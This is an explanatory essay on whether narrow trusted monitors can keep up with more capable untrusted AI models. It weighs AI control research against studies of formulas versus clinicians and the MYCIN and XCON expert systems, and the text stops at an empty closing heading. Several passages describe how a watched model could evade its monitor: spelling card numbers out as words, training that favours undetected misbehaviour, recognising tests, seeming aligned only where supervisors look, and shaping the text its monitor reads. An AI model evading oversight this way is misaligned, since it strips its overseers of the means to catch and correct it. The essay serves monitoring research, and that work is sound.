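# Can narrow trusted monitors keep pace with general untrusted AI models?

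## Trusted monitors and what keeping pace means

A trusted monitor is an AI model or computer program that checks the work of another, more capable model, and that its operators judge unlikely to deceive them. The more capable model is called untrusted because nobody has established that it behaves well, although it may. Developers want such monitors because they increasingly deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that these agents will always do what they should. The idea of using a weaker model as the monitor comes from AI control research, which looks for ways to use capable models safely even if some of them work against their operators. The worry is that untrusted models keep improving, and a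 monitor chosen partly for its weakness may at some point be unable to understand the work it is checking.

### The set-up

The untrusted model proposes an action, such as a command that changes a file on a company's server. Before the command runs, the monitor reads it, along with any context the developer supplies, and returns a score, say from 0 to 100, for how suspicious it looks. Actions go ahead unless they score above a threshold the developer chose in advance, which triggers either an automatic safeguard, such as a block, or a review by a person.

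*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A narrower sense, which is easier to measure, is how well a given monitor can judge one stated property of a model's behaviour from the material the monitor receives.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things a monitor can examine: the model's actions in the outside world, its messages to other AI systems, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output). People cannot read activations directly, so developers train an activation probe, a very small classifier that takes them as input. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues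 (2026) treat monitoring actions alone as a minimum. It works when the harmful act is plainly incriminating, but they do not think it is enough by itself. Developers also use several monitors in sequence. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and human responders.

### Why a weaker checker may be easier to trust

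A monitor is "trusted" when its operators think they can rule out that it would knowingly pass bad work. It can still be inaccurate, and a clever opponent can still fool it. Intent is hardly an issue for a formula or a keyword filter, because it has no aims and a person can read all of it.

A language model is a harder case. To deceive its operators, it would have to recognise that it is serving as a monitor, work out which false reports would go unnoticed, and keep its reports consistent over many cases. Developers can test for these abilities. If a model fails badly, they have a reason to trust it without knowing its motives. This reason weakens as models get stronger, because a capable model might fail the tests on purpose.

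An alternative is to have a second copy of the untrusted model do the checking, since it could follow everything the first copy does. But if one copy is working against its operators, the other probably is too, and it could report bad actions as good. Developers often accept some of this risk, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier agent watching another as the typical arrangement. Evidence that a developer's monitors would detect a rogue agent is not evidence that the monitors deserve trust, or vice versa, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats these as separate claims that independent evaluators should test inside the developer.

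People who check computer-generated proofs face the same trade-off. *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on that subject, states that "A weak trusted system is more trusted" but can confirm only small steps. Anyone who relies on such a system has to break the work into pieces it can handle.

### Weak is one thing, narrow another

Discussions of trusted monitors tend to conflate weakness with narrowness. A checker is weak if it has less general ability than the model it checks, and narrow if it exists to judge one kind of thing. A narrow checker may be a rule, a formula, a program or a small model. A chess engine, for example, is very narrow, but it judges chess positions better than any human player. A small general-purpose chatbot from some years ago is weak but not narrow, because it will give opinions on any subject, though often poor ones. A crude keyword filter is both weak and narrow.

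How much the capability gap, the difference in general ability between a monitor and the model it checks, matters depends on whether the monitor is narrow or general. For example, a short program can block any outgoing message that contains a payment-card number. Card numbers have a fixed range of lengths and end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so the program has a specification, an exact statement of the property it tests. The program has far less general ability than a frontier model, but this makes no difference when the card number is in the usual format. The gap could matter a lot for a weak general monitor, which has to judge what the other model is trying to do.

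### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of bad cases it flags and FN is the number it misses. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of harmless cases it flags and TN is the number it passes. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises both rates, so each pair of rates describes the monitor at only one threshold.

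To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

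The AUROC is convenient, but it can hide what an operator most needs to know, which is how many harmful actions a monitor catches at a tolerable false positive rate. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves*, a paper on medical prediction, points out that curves of quite different shapes can enclose the same area. For example, suppose monitor A recognises 60% of harmful actions with certainty and cannot tell the other 40% from harmless ones, while monitor B recognises 60% of harmless actions with certainty and scores the other 40% just like harmful ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. If each threshold is set so that only 1% of harmless actions raise an alarm, monitor A still catches about 60 of every 100 harmful actions, while monitor B catches two or three. It is therefore common to fix the tolerable false positive rate first and then measure the true positive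 rate.

How low the false positive rate must be depends on the base rate, which is the fraction of the cases the monitor checks that are harmful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones. It catches 90 and misses 10. The false alarms come from the other 999,900 actions, so even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real catches. The last column of the table assumes that a person spends five minutes on each alarm.

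| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 840 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | about 90 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | about 16 hours |

In the top row, catching more of the harmful actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds that a random action is harmful (here 1 to 9,999) multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. The true positive rate can't exceed 1, so past a certain point only a lower false positive rate helps. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* similarly concludes that, on reasonable assumptions,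 false alarms are the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

A monitor can become less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a new model misbehaves less often than the old one, so that harmful actions fall from 100 in a million to 10 in a million. If the monitor is unchanged and has a 0.1% false positive rate, the share of its alarms that are real falls from about 8% to under 1%. Reviewers who find nothing in a hundred alarms in a row may stop checking carefully.

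### Three ways to fall behind

#### The evidence is not in view

Some failures occur because the monitor's input lacks the information needed to catch them, however capable the monitor is. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, expresses this as a formula. Xu considers a system that serves many customers and may leak one customer's data to another. The monitor sees only a single exchange, in which the system states a detail such as a delivery address. If the address is plausible, the monitor cannot tell from the exchange whose it is.

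The formula uses balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes. For any monitor that sees one exchange, however capable,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the exchanges from clean runs differ from the exchanges from leaking runs. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof takes a few lines. A monitor sorts exchanges into those it approves and those it blocks, and its advantage over guessing is half the difference between how often clean runs and leaking runs land among the approved. TV is by definition the largest such difference that any sorting can achieve.

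Suppose that in 30% of leaks the system outputs a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood group where an address belongs, and that the other 70% look just like clean exchanges. Then TV is 0.3 and the ceiling is 65%. A simple check for values of the wrong kind reaches that ceiling, with a true positive rate of 30% and no false alarms. A far more intelligent monitor would do no better. Different evidence would help, such as the customer's address on file, or a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed, to see whether the answer changes too.

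A similar limit applies to reading a model's reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that a chain of thought can improve on a guess from the prompt alone only if it carries information about the property the monitor is looking for. Reasoning can be related to the output and still lack this information. For example, it might show how the model will lay out a piece of code but not whether the code cheats on its tests.

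#### The monitor cannot read the evidence

In other cases the signs are present, but the monitor doesn't pick up on them. Xu divides these failures into two kinds. In the first, the monitor lacks the necessary knowledge, as when only someone with a list of valid account codes could see that a code is wrong. In the second, the monitor fails to use knowledge it already has, which need not come from low ability. For example, a monitor might have learned what an address looks like but not use that knowledge to check.

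Anwar and colleagues divide the problem differently, into prediction and judgement. A monitor that reads a chain of thought has to predict from the reasoning what the model will do, then judge whether that would be bad. They call error in the prediction the "information gap" and error in the judgement "elicitation error", and they show that the two together bound how far a real monitor falls short of an ideal one. The name "information gap" is a little misleading, since the information is in the text and the monitor misreads it. More capacity, more computing time or better instructions can reduce elicitation error. To close the information gap, the monitor needs a better model of the system it watches, which it could get, for instance, by training on samples of that system's reasoning and outputs.

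Their analysis also implies that the information gap is zero when the untrusted model monitors itself, since nothing predicts a model's behaviour from its reasoning better than the model itself. Operators therefore have the least reason to trust the monitor that is best placed to interpret the evidence.

#### The watched system adapts

An adaptive opponent changes its behaviour in response to the checker. The card-number program meets its specification perfectly, but a model that writes the digits out as words will get past it every time. A model can adapt in this way without planning to. If a developer rewards a model during training for satisfying a monitor, the training can favour whatever satisfies the monitor, including bad behaviour that the monitor fails to detect. A developer who discards each version of a model that sets off alarms, and keeps the version that does not, applies the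 same pressure more slowly.

Adaptation by the untrusted model contributes to the other two problems, because it can remove evidence from view or make it harder to read. It is also a separate problem because it undermines measurement. A true positive rate measured on last year's test cases describes how well the monitor detected last year's behaviour. UK AISI also lists, among the pressures already visible, that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A rate measured in a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Adaptation also favours the untrusted model because the monitor has to handle every strategy the model might try, and only one has to work.

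### Fixed and renewed monitors

Whether a monitor keeps pace depends on whether anyone maintains it. A fixed monitor isn't changed after it is built, while a renewed monitor gets new rules, new training examples or a stronger underlying model. UK AISI, for example, revised a monitor for cheating in its tests of AI models several times to reduce false positives, and warns that it may still miss some cases. A fixed monitor's failure is weak evidence about what a renewed one could do, and a renewed monitor's success is partly due to the people who update it.

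Updating a monitor requires finding examples of the newest misbehaviour, which the old monitor was likely to miss. If the monitor is a trusted model, developers must also establish that a stronger replacement can be trusted, and it is harder to argue that this model is too weak to be dangerous. The best trusted model could improve every year and still fall further behind the best untrusted one.

Whether it matters that a monitor falls behind the untrusted model depends on whether its task requires a small gap between the two or an absolute level of skill. A teacher marking a multiple-choice test with an answer key only needs to match letters, however brilliant the pupils are. The same teacher may need to know nearly as much as the writer to judge whether an essay contains a cleverly disguised falsehood. Once a monitor is good enough for a task like marking the test, it stays good enough however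 strong the untrusted model becomes, but a task like judging the essay requires more skill as the untrusted model improves. Tasks can also change from one kind to the other. In a personal note on *Loss of Oversight*, its lead author, Jordan Taylor, says part of the dominant problem is that models are taking on tasks that are harder for people to understand or oversee.

### Two expectations about the gap

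Some researchers expect the gap to be tolerable because checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Wei's examples in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* are sudoku and crosswords, which take a long time to solve and very little time to check. AI researchers call the model that produces an answer the generator, and the model or program that judges it the verifier. Much of what monitors look for also seems easier to recognize than to carry out. Finding a way into a protected server takes expertise, but understanding a log entry that shows an agent opened a file it shouldn't have takes almost none. On this view, a verifier can be much less capable than the generator and still be useful, especially if developers make the generator show its work in small steps.

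Stronger models may instead make subtler errors. A weak model's bad code fails to run, while a strong model's may run, pass its tests and contain one flaw that only an expert would find. There would then be fewer errors overall, but a lower chance of catching each one. Deliberate deception makes this problem worse. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes the concern that a strong model may appear aligned where its weak supervisor can look and misbehave where the supervisor cannot perceive or evaluate the result, a risk that would grow with the gap between them.

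These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because sudoku has exact rules, the checker sees everything, and nobody is trying to fool the checker. We don't yet know how much AI monitoring resembles sudoku in those respects. Researchers could test this directly by using one monitor, at a fixed false positive rate, on a series of increasingly capable models and measuring its true positive rate. That rate should stay roughly steady if checking really is easier, and fall if the models' bad behavior becomes too subtle for the monitor to catch. It may fall first on the rare cases that would do the most harm, where there are the fewest examples to measure it with.

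## Simple formulas against clinical judgement

Psychologists were comparing narrow checkers with general judges long before AI monitoring existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to turn a file of facts about a person into a forecast, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a patient will recover. A professional can read the file and form an opinion, which psychologists call clinical prediction. Or a clerk can put the facts into a formula or table that always gives the same answer for the same facts, which they call statistical or mechanical prediction. The formula has no general ability, so the professional would easily make better forecasts if general ability determined accuracy.

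### The record

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison to 1928. The sociologist Burgess went through the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 facts, which experts considered favourable or unfavourable, applied to each one. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

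In 1943 Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, an eight-page personal form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Meehl found about 20 such studies by 1954. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after a later correction turned the clinicians' one apparent win into a tie. The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

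In Grove and Meehl's version of the tally for the same 136 studies, the formula did better in 64, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were near-ties. They counted a study as a near-tie if the difference was smaller than that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Professional training and experience made little difference. The eight studies that favoured the clinicians had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the clinicians' additional information. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, but it is reasonable for 8 studies out of 136.

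Nearly half of these results are ties, so "formulas beat experts" slightly overstates them. But a monitor is still worth having if it keeps up with a more general judge at a fraction of the cost.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

A formula fitted to past outcomes has an advantage because it is built using the correct answers to earlier cases. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested formulas without that advantage. It used data from 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and 29 clinical psychologists each rated every patient's set of scores from least to most psychotic.

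For each psychologist, Goldberg then built a linear model, which multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the models, 86% were more accurate than the psychologists they were built from. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

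This looks paradoxical, because everything in the model came from the psychologist. The explanation is an identity called the lens-model equation:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcome.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear prediction of it from the available facts. It measures how predictable the world is by adding things up.
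- Rs is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the linear model of the judge. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two linear models, one of the outcome and one of the judge.
- C is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge's departures from the linear rule tend to be in the right direction.

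The model of the judge applies its rule with perfect consistency, so its Rs is 1. The term containing C is then zero, and the model's correlation with the outcome is G·Re.

Suppose Re and Rs are both 0.7, G is 0.95 and C is 0.05. The judge has nearly the right rule but follows it loosely, and the departures are almost pure noise. The judge's correlation with the outcome is (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (0.05 × 0.51), or about 0.49. The model's is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. To match the model, the judge would need a C of about 0.39, so the departures would have to contain a good deal of real insight.

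Replacing Goldberg's psychologists with models of their own judgements raised accuracy by only 0.03, much less than in the example. The psychologists followed their own rules more closely than the judge in the example did (their average Rs was 0.77), and some of their departures from those rules were useful. Inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about 0.07, and the useful part of their departures offset a little over half of that.

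Averaging also removes noise. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model. A linear model of that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out the individual lapses, so the linear model had little noise left to remove and lost some insight.

### Even crude weights work

If a model of the judge succeeds by extracting the judge's wisdom, its weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this by Dawes and Corrigan. They put all the facts on a common scale and gave each the correct sign, so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study, and also tried weighting every fact equally. The table gives the correlations with the true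 outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
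| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five studies. Goldberg's result therefore seems to come mostly from adding the scores consistently, and little from the psychologists' sense of how important each score was.

Weights matter little because different weightings of the same facts give similar totals. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.8, although the relative weight of X is four times as large in the second. A sum can also approximate a rule that isn't additive. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products of size, eccentricity and greyness, and the equal-weight sum still correlated 0.97 with it.

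Fitted weights do predict better than equal weights when there is enough data. With all 861 of Goldberg's patients, ordinary regression on the diagnoses reached 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula.

None of this makes the expert dispensable. Somebody has to decide which facts to use, and to record them so that they point in a known direction. Dawes thinks that people do this well and combine the results badly, and his best example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival. (The diagnosis programs of later decades tried to write down much more of what experts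 know.)

How the inputs are coded can determine whether a model of a judge beats the judge. Dawes knew of one published exception to Goldberg's finding, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of the officers 72%. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and rebuilt the models, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were modelled on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

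The formulas beat the experts but were still not very accurate. The best possible linear formula on Goldberg's data had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnosis, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. A monitor this accurate would produce far too many false alarms if harmful actions were rare.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Any sensible person would overrule the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. There may be many such facts, each very rare but together affecting a good number of cases.

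Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians can't usually be right in most of their disagreements with the formula. If the two disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is right each time, so a clinician who was right in 12 of the 20 would finish four ahead overall. But the studies generally find clinicians level or behind. Clinicians seem to see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none, and they more easily remember the times when overruling the formula would have helped than the times when it would have hurt.

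Grove and Meehl admit that this argument is weaker than it first appears, because many disagreements between clinician and formula don't involve a special fact. The clinician may be weighing the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Deliberate overrides could be right more often than not, yet their benefit might not show in the overall results because of these errors. Forbidding overrides would then make clinicians less accurate. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated deliberate overrides from these errors. They suggest letting experts overrule a formula, but only rarely and on clear grounds. A hip cast qualifies because anyone can verify it and nobody disputes its effect on walking, whereas a psychiatrist's hunch about a patient's hidden motives meets neither condition.

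### Language models as the general judge

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 Thinking on the records of 201 patients who had bled from a burst artery in the brain. The model had to predict which patients would later suffer a loss of blood supply to the brain, which happened to 60 of them. Across three stages of the illness, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for two intensive care specialists and 0.67 to 0.72 for simple established scores. With only 60 positive cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong.

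The model also gave nearly the same estimates when Ay and colleagues repeated the questions. This matters for Goldberg's argument because a formula's advantage over a human judge comes partly from the human's inconsistency. A language model's estimates contain much less noise for a formula to remove, so if the model does worse than a formula, it is probably using the wrong facts or weighing them badly.

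Models built for one prediction task and trained on recorded outcomes have so far been harder for general models to match than simple scores have. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) concludes that frontier models without special training give realistic estimates of how long patients will live, but generally trail statistical methods built for the purpose. In *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 without such training did worse than GRU-D, a specialised network for patient records, by 7 points on one benchmark and 47 on another, on a 100-point scale that rewards catching bad cases with few false alarms. The same researchers then trained a language model for the task, which averaged 57.4 over five benchmarks, against 55.5 for GRU-D. GRU-D's lead therefore seems to have come from its training rather than its narrowness, and a general model can be given the same training.

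One result strongly favours language models. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification* (2026) describes a score, built with a language model, for patients who have several illnesses at once. The score reached 0.81 on a measure similar to AUROC, against 0.61 for the best conventional index, and it stayed ahead in eight other groups of patients. The conventional indices may have been weak baselines, but the lead is too large and consistent to dismiss.

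Other studies measure how closely language models agree with clinicians or formulas. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) had eleven language models apply SCORE2, a European formula for ten-year heart risk, to 30 invented patients. All eleven identified the risk factors almost perfectly, but their final risk categories agreed only moderately with those of a panel of cardiologists, and ten of them underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. Dawes described a similar pattern in people, and the result suggests using the language model to read the notes and a formula to calculate the risk. But invented patients have no outcomes, so the study cannot show whether the model or the formula predicts illness better. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) has the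 same limitation, because it compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a nine-item rule for suspected lung clots on all 384 possible combinations of findings rather than on real patients.

### What the formulas depended on

The formulas used inputs that mean much the same thing from one year to the next, such as age, test scores and the number of earlier convictions. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula usually still works in a new clinic, since slightly wrong weights reduce its accuracy only a little, but they assume that the new patients are not too different from the old ones. Developers who monitor AI agents can't rely on a similar assumption about new models, because each one may write, plan and use its tools differently.

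The researchers also had recorded outcomes. Parole boards knew who had broken parole, and universities knew what grades their students got. Even Goldberg, whose method builds a model without outcomes, needed 861 diagnoses to show that the models worked. A developer often lacks this kind of record for the cases that matter most, because an agent that successfully hides a harmful action leaves a log in which the action looks harmless.

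Finally, nobody was trying to fool the formula. A prisoner can't change his age or his past convictions, and a student who wants a better score from Sarbin's equation mostly has to become a better student. But an untrusted model writes much of the text that its monitor reads, so it can change the monitor's inputs without changing its own actions.

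## Hand-built expert systems in medicine and industry

The formulas Meehl reviewed combined a few facts, and researchers needed records of past cases to fit or test them. In the 1970s AI researchers began building programs that held much more of a specialist's knowledge, which they got by questioning the specialist. These programs, called expert systems, were narrow checkers and advisers that each dealt with one kind of problem, such as choosing an antibiotic. At least one did as well as specialists within the decade. Most of the early commercial ones were out of use by 1992, for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked.

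### Rules and the engine that chains them

An expert system has a knowledge base of if-then rules and a separate inference engine, a general program that works out which rules apply to a case and what follows from them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, place such programs between simpler software and research systems that reason from first principles, which were too slow for large problems. Engineers interviewed experts and wrote down what they said, and the program mostly solved problems with ready-made tactics. Such a rule records what experts have found to work, usually without the reason, so the program cannot tell when the reason no longer holds.

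MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised doctors on treating serious infections. One clue it used can be written roughly as the rule "if the patient has meningitis and had headache and other neurological symptoms for at least a week before admission, then tuberculosis is a possible cause". Because such conclusions are uncertain, MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

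The engine worked backwards from its goal. To judge whether tuberculosis was likely, it looked up the rules that had tuberculosis in their "then" part and tried to establish their "if" parts. Some of those conditions were the conclusions of other rules, so it checked those rules in the same way until it reached facts that only the doctor could supply, and prompted the doctor for them. It then combined the evidence into an estimate for each organism and selected drugs to cover the likely ones, taking account of allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug.

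Because several rules could point to the same organism, MYCIN could often do without one piece of evidence. One patient had purpura, a purple rash that suggests meningococcal meningitis. If the doctor had overlooked the rash, the program would still have recommended treatment for that disease based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

### The blinded test of MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared MYCIN with doctors on ten patients with infectious meningitis. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection. Treatment had to be chosen before anyone had identified the organism. Five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student worked from the same written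 summaries as MYCIN. They could consult any book and had no time limit. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each specialist first chose a treatment, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

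| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most raters | Cases (of 10) where a treatable organism was left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 52 acceptable ratings, two more than the best faculty member. A statistical test ruled out that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is not surprising because the student scored only 30%. Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN above the specialists, but they support the weaker conclusion that its advice was about as good as theirs.

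MYCIN's winning score was only 65%, mainly because the raters disagreed with each other. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin. Four raters had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable, so no prescriber could have satisfied all eight. Developers of AI monitors face the same difficulty when the people who label the test cases disagree about what counts as harmful.

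The treatments actually given show why catching every bad case is not enough. They covered every treatable organism, but the county hospital's doctors did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN covered every organism with fewer drugs. In monitoring terms, both had a perfect true positive rate on these ten patients, but MYCIN had fewer false positives.

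People also did some of the hardest work in the test. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so MYCIN was never tested on an illness its rules didn't cover. Someone had also already written a clear summary of each patient's history, examination and laboratory results. A narrow checker that does very well on such cases can still depend on the people who select and prepare them.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

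MYCIN never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and said that ordinary clinical use would require more evaluation of its reliability and effectiveness. The blinded test largely settled whether the advice was good, but Yu and colleagues listed several open questions that a better set of rules would not have answered: whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost, and how the law would treat it.

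A doctor also had to answer a long series of typed questions to get advice, while the patient might be dangerously ill and the relevant facts were on paper. Because meningitis is rare, most doctors would need the program only occasionally and would have little chance to get used to it.

The knowledge also had to be kept up to date. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's strong performance partly to frequent updating. In one test case, the best treatment was a drug combination that had so far appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. MYCIN's result in 1979 therefore depended partly on the people who read those journals, and a hospital that adopted the program would have needed someone to keep reading them.

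### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Checking orders at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was a problem better suited to rules. Customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders contained incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which held up production, and several attempts to automate the work with ordinary programs had failed. John McDermott and associates at Carnegie-Mellon University built an expert system called R1, later renamed XCON, for the task. It checked each order, added any missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets.

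By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. That accuracy is far higher than MYCIN's 65%, but the tasks are very different. Whether two components fit together is a matter of fact, so XCON had something close to a full specification, and its answers, unlike MYCIN's, could be judged without a vote by eight specialists.

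The specification kept changing, however, because DEC kept changing its products. Polit, an AI specialist at DEC, says in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by the mid-1980s. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the count later reached as many as 6,000 by some estimates. They also cite DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year.

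If the rules changed at the same rate as the product knowledge, then a set of 6,000 would need 2,400 to 3,000 changes a year, or about ten every working day. An abandoned copy would go out of date quickly. If the changes fell on the rules at random, 50% to 60% of them would still be correct after one year and only 25% to 36% after two. (In practice some rules would change repeatedly and others never, so part of the copy would last longer.)

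DEC set up its own group to take over maintenance of XCON from Carnegie-Mellon, but most of its members were engineers who knew little about AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university to take charge of the system. When a related program for sales staff arrived, the XCON group had no time to look after it, so DEC had to train more people. Its training programme eventually consisted of a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

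Size also weakened one of the main reasons for trusting rules: a person can read them. Any one of XCON's rules was readable, but Wright and colleagues say that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. DEC divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. A new rule could trigger other rules or prevent them from applying, so a maintainer could not predict all its effects from its text alone. A monitor made of thousands of rules may therefore be much harder to vouch for than a formula with 11 weights, even though neither has aims of its own.

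Better tools reduced the work involved. Wright and colleagues built PROSE, a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They wrote its knowledge as descriptions of products, in a language that could detect many contradictions automatically. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots shared by two kinds of circuit pack, so the number of the first kind can be at most seven minus the number of the second. An engineer can check this rule against the drawings, and the program can reject any order that breaks it. PROSE could produce a valid order or check one that a customer had put together by hand. The developers could not control the timing of updates, because a new product needed new rules on the day it went on sale.

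### What became of the early systems

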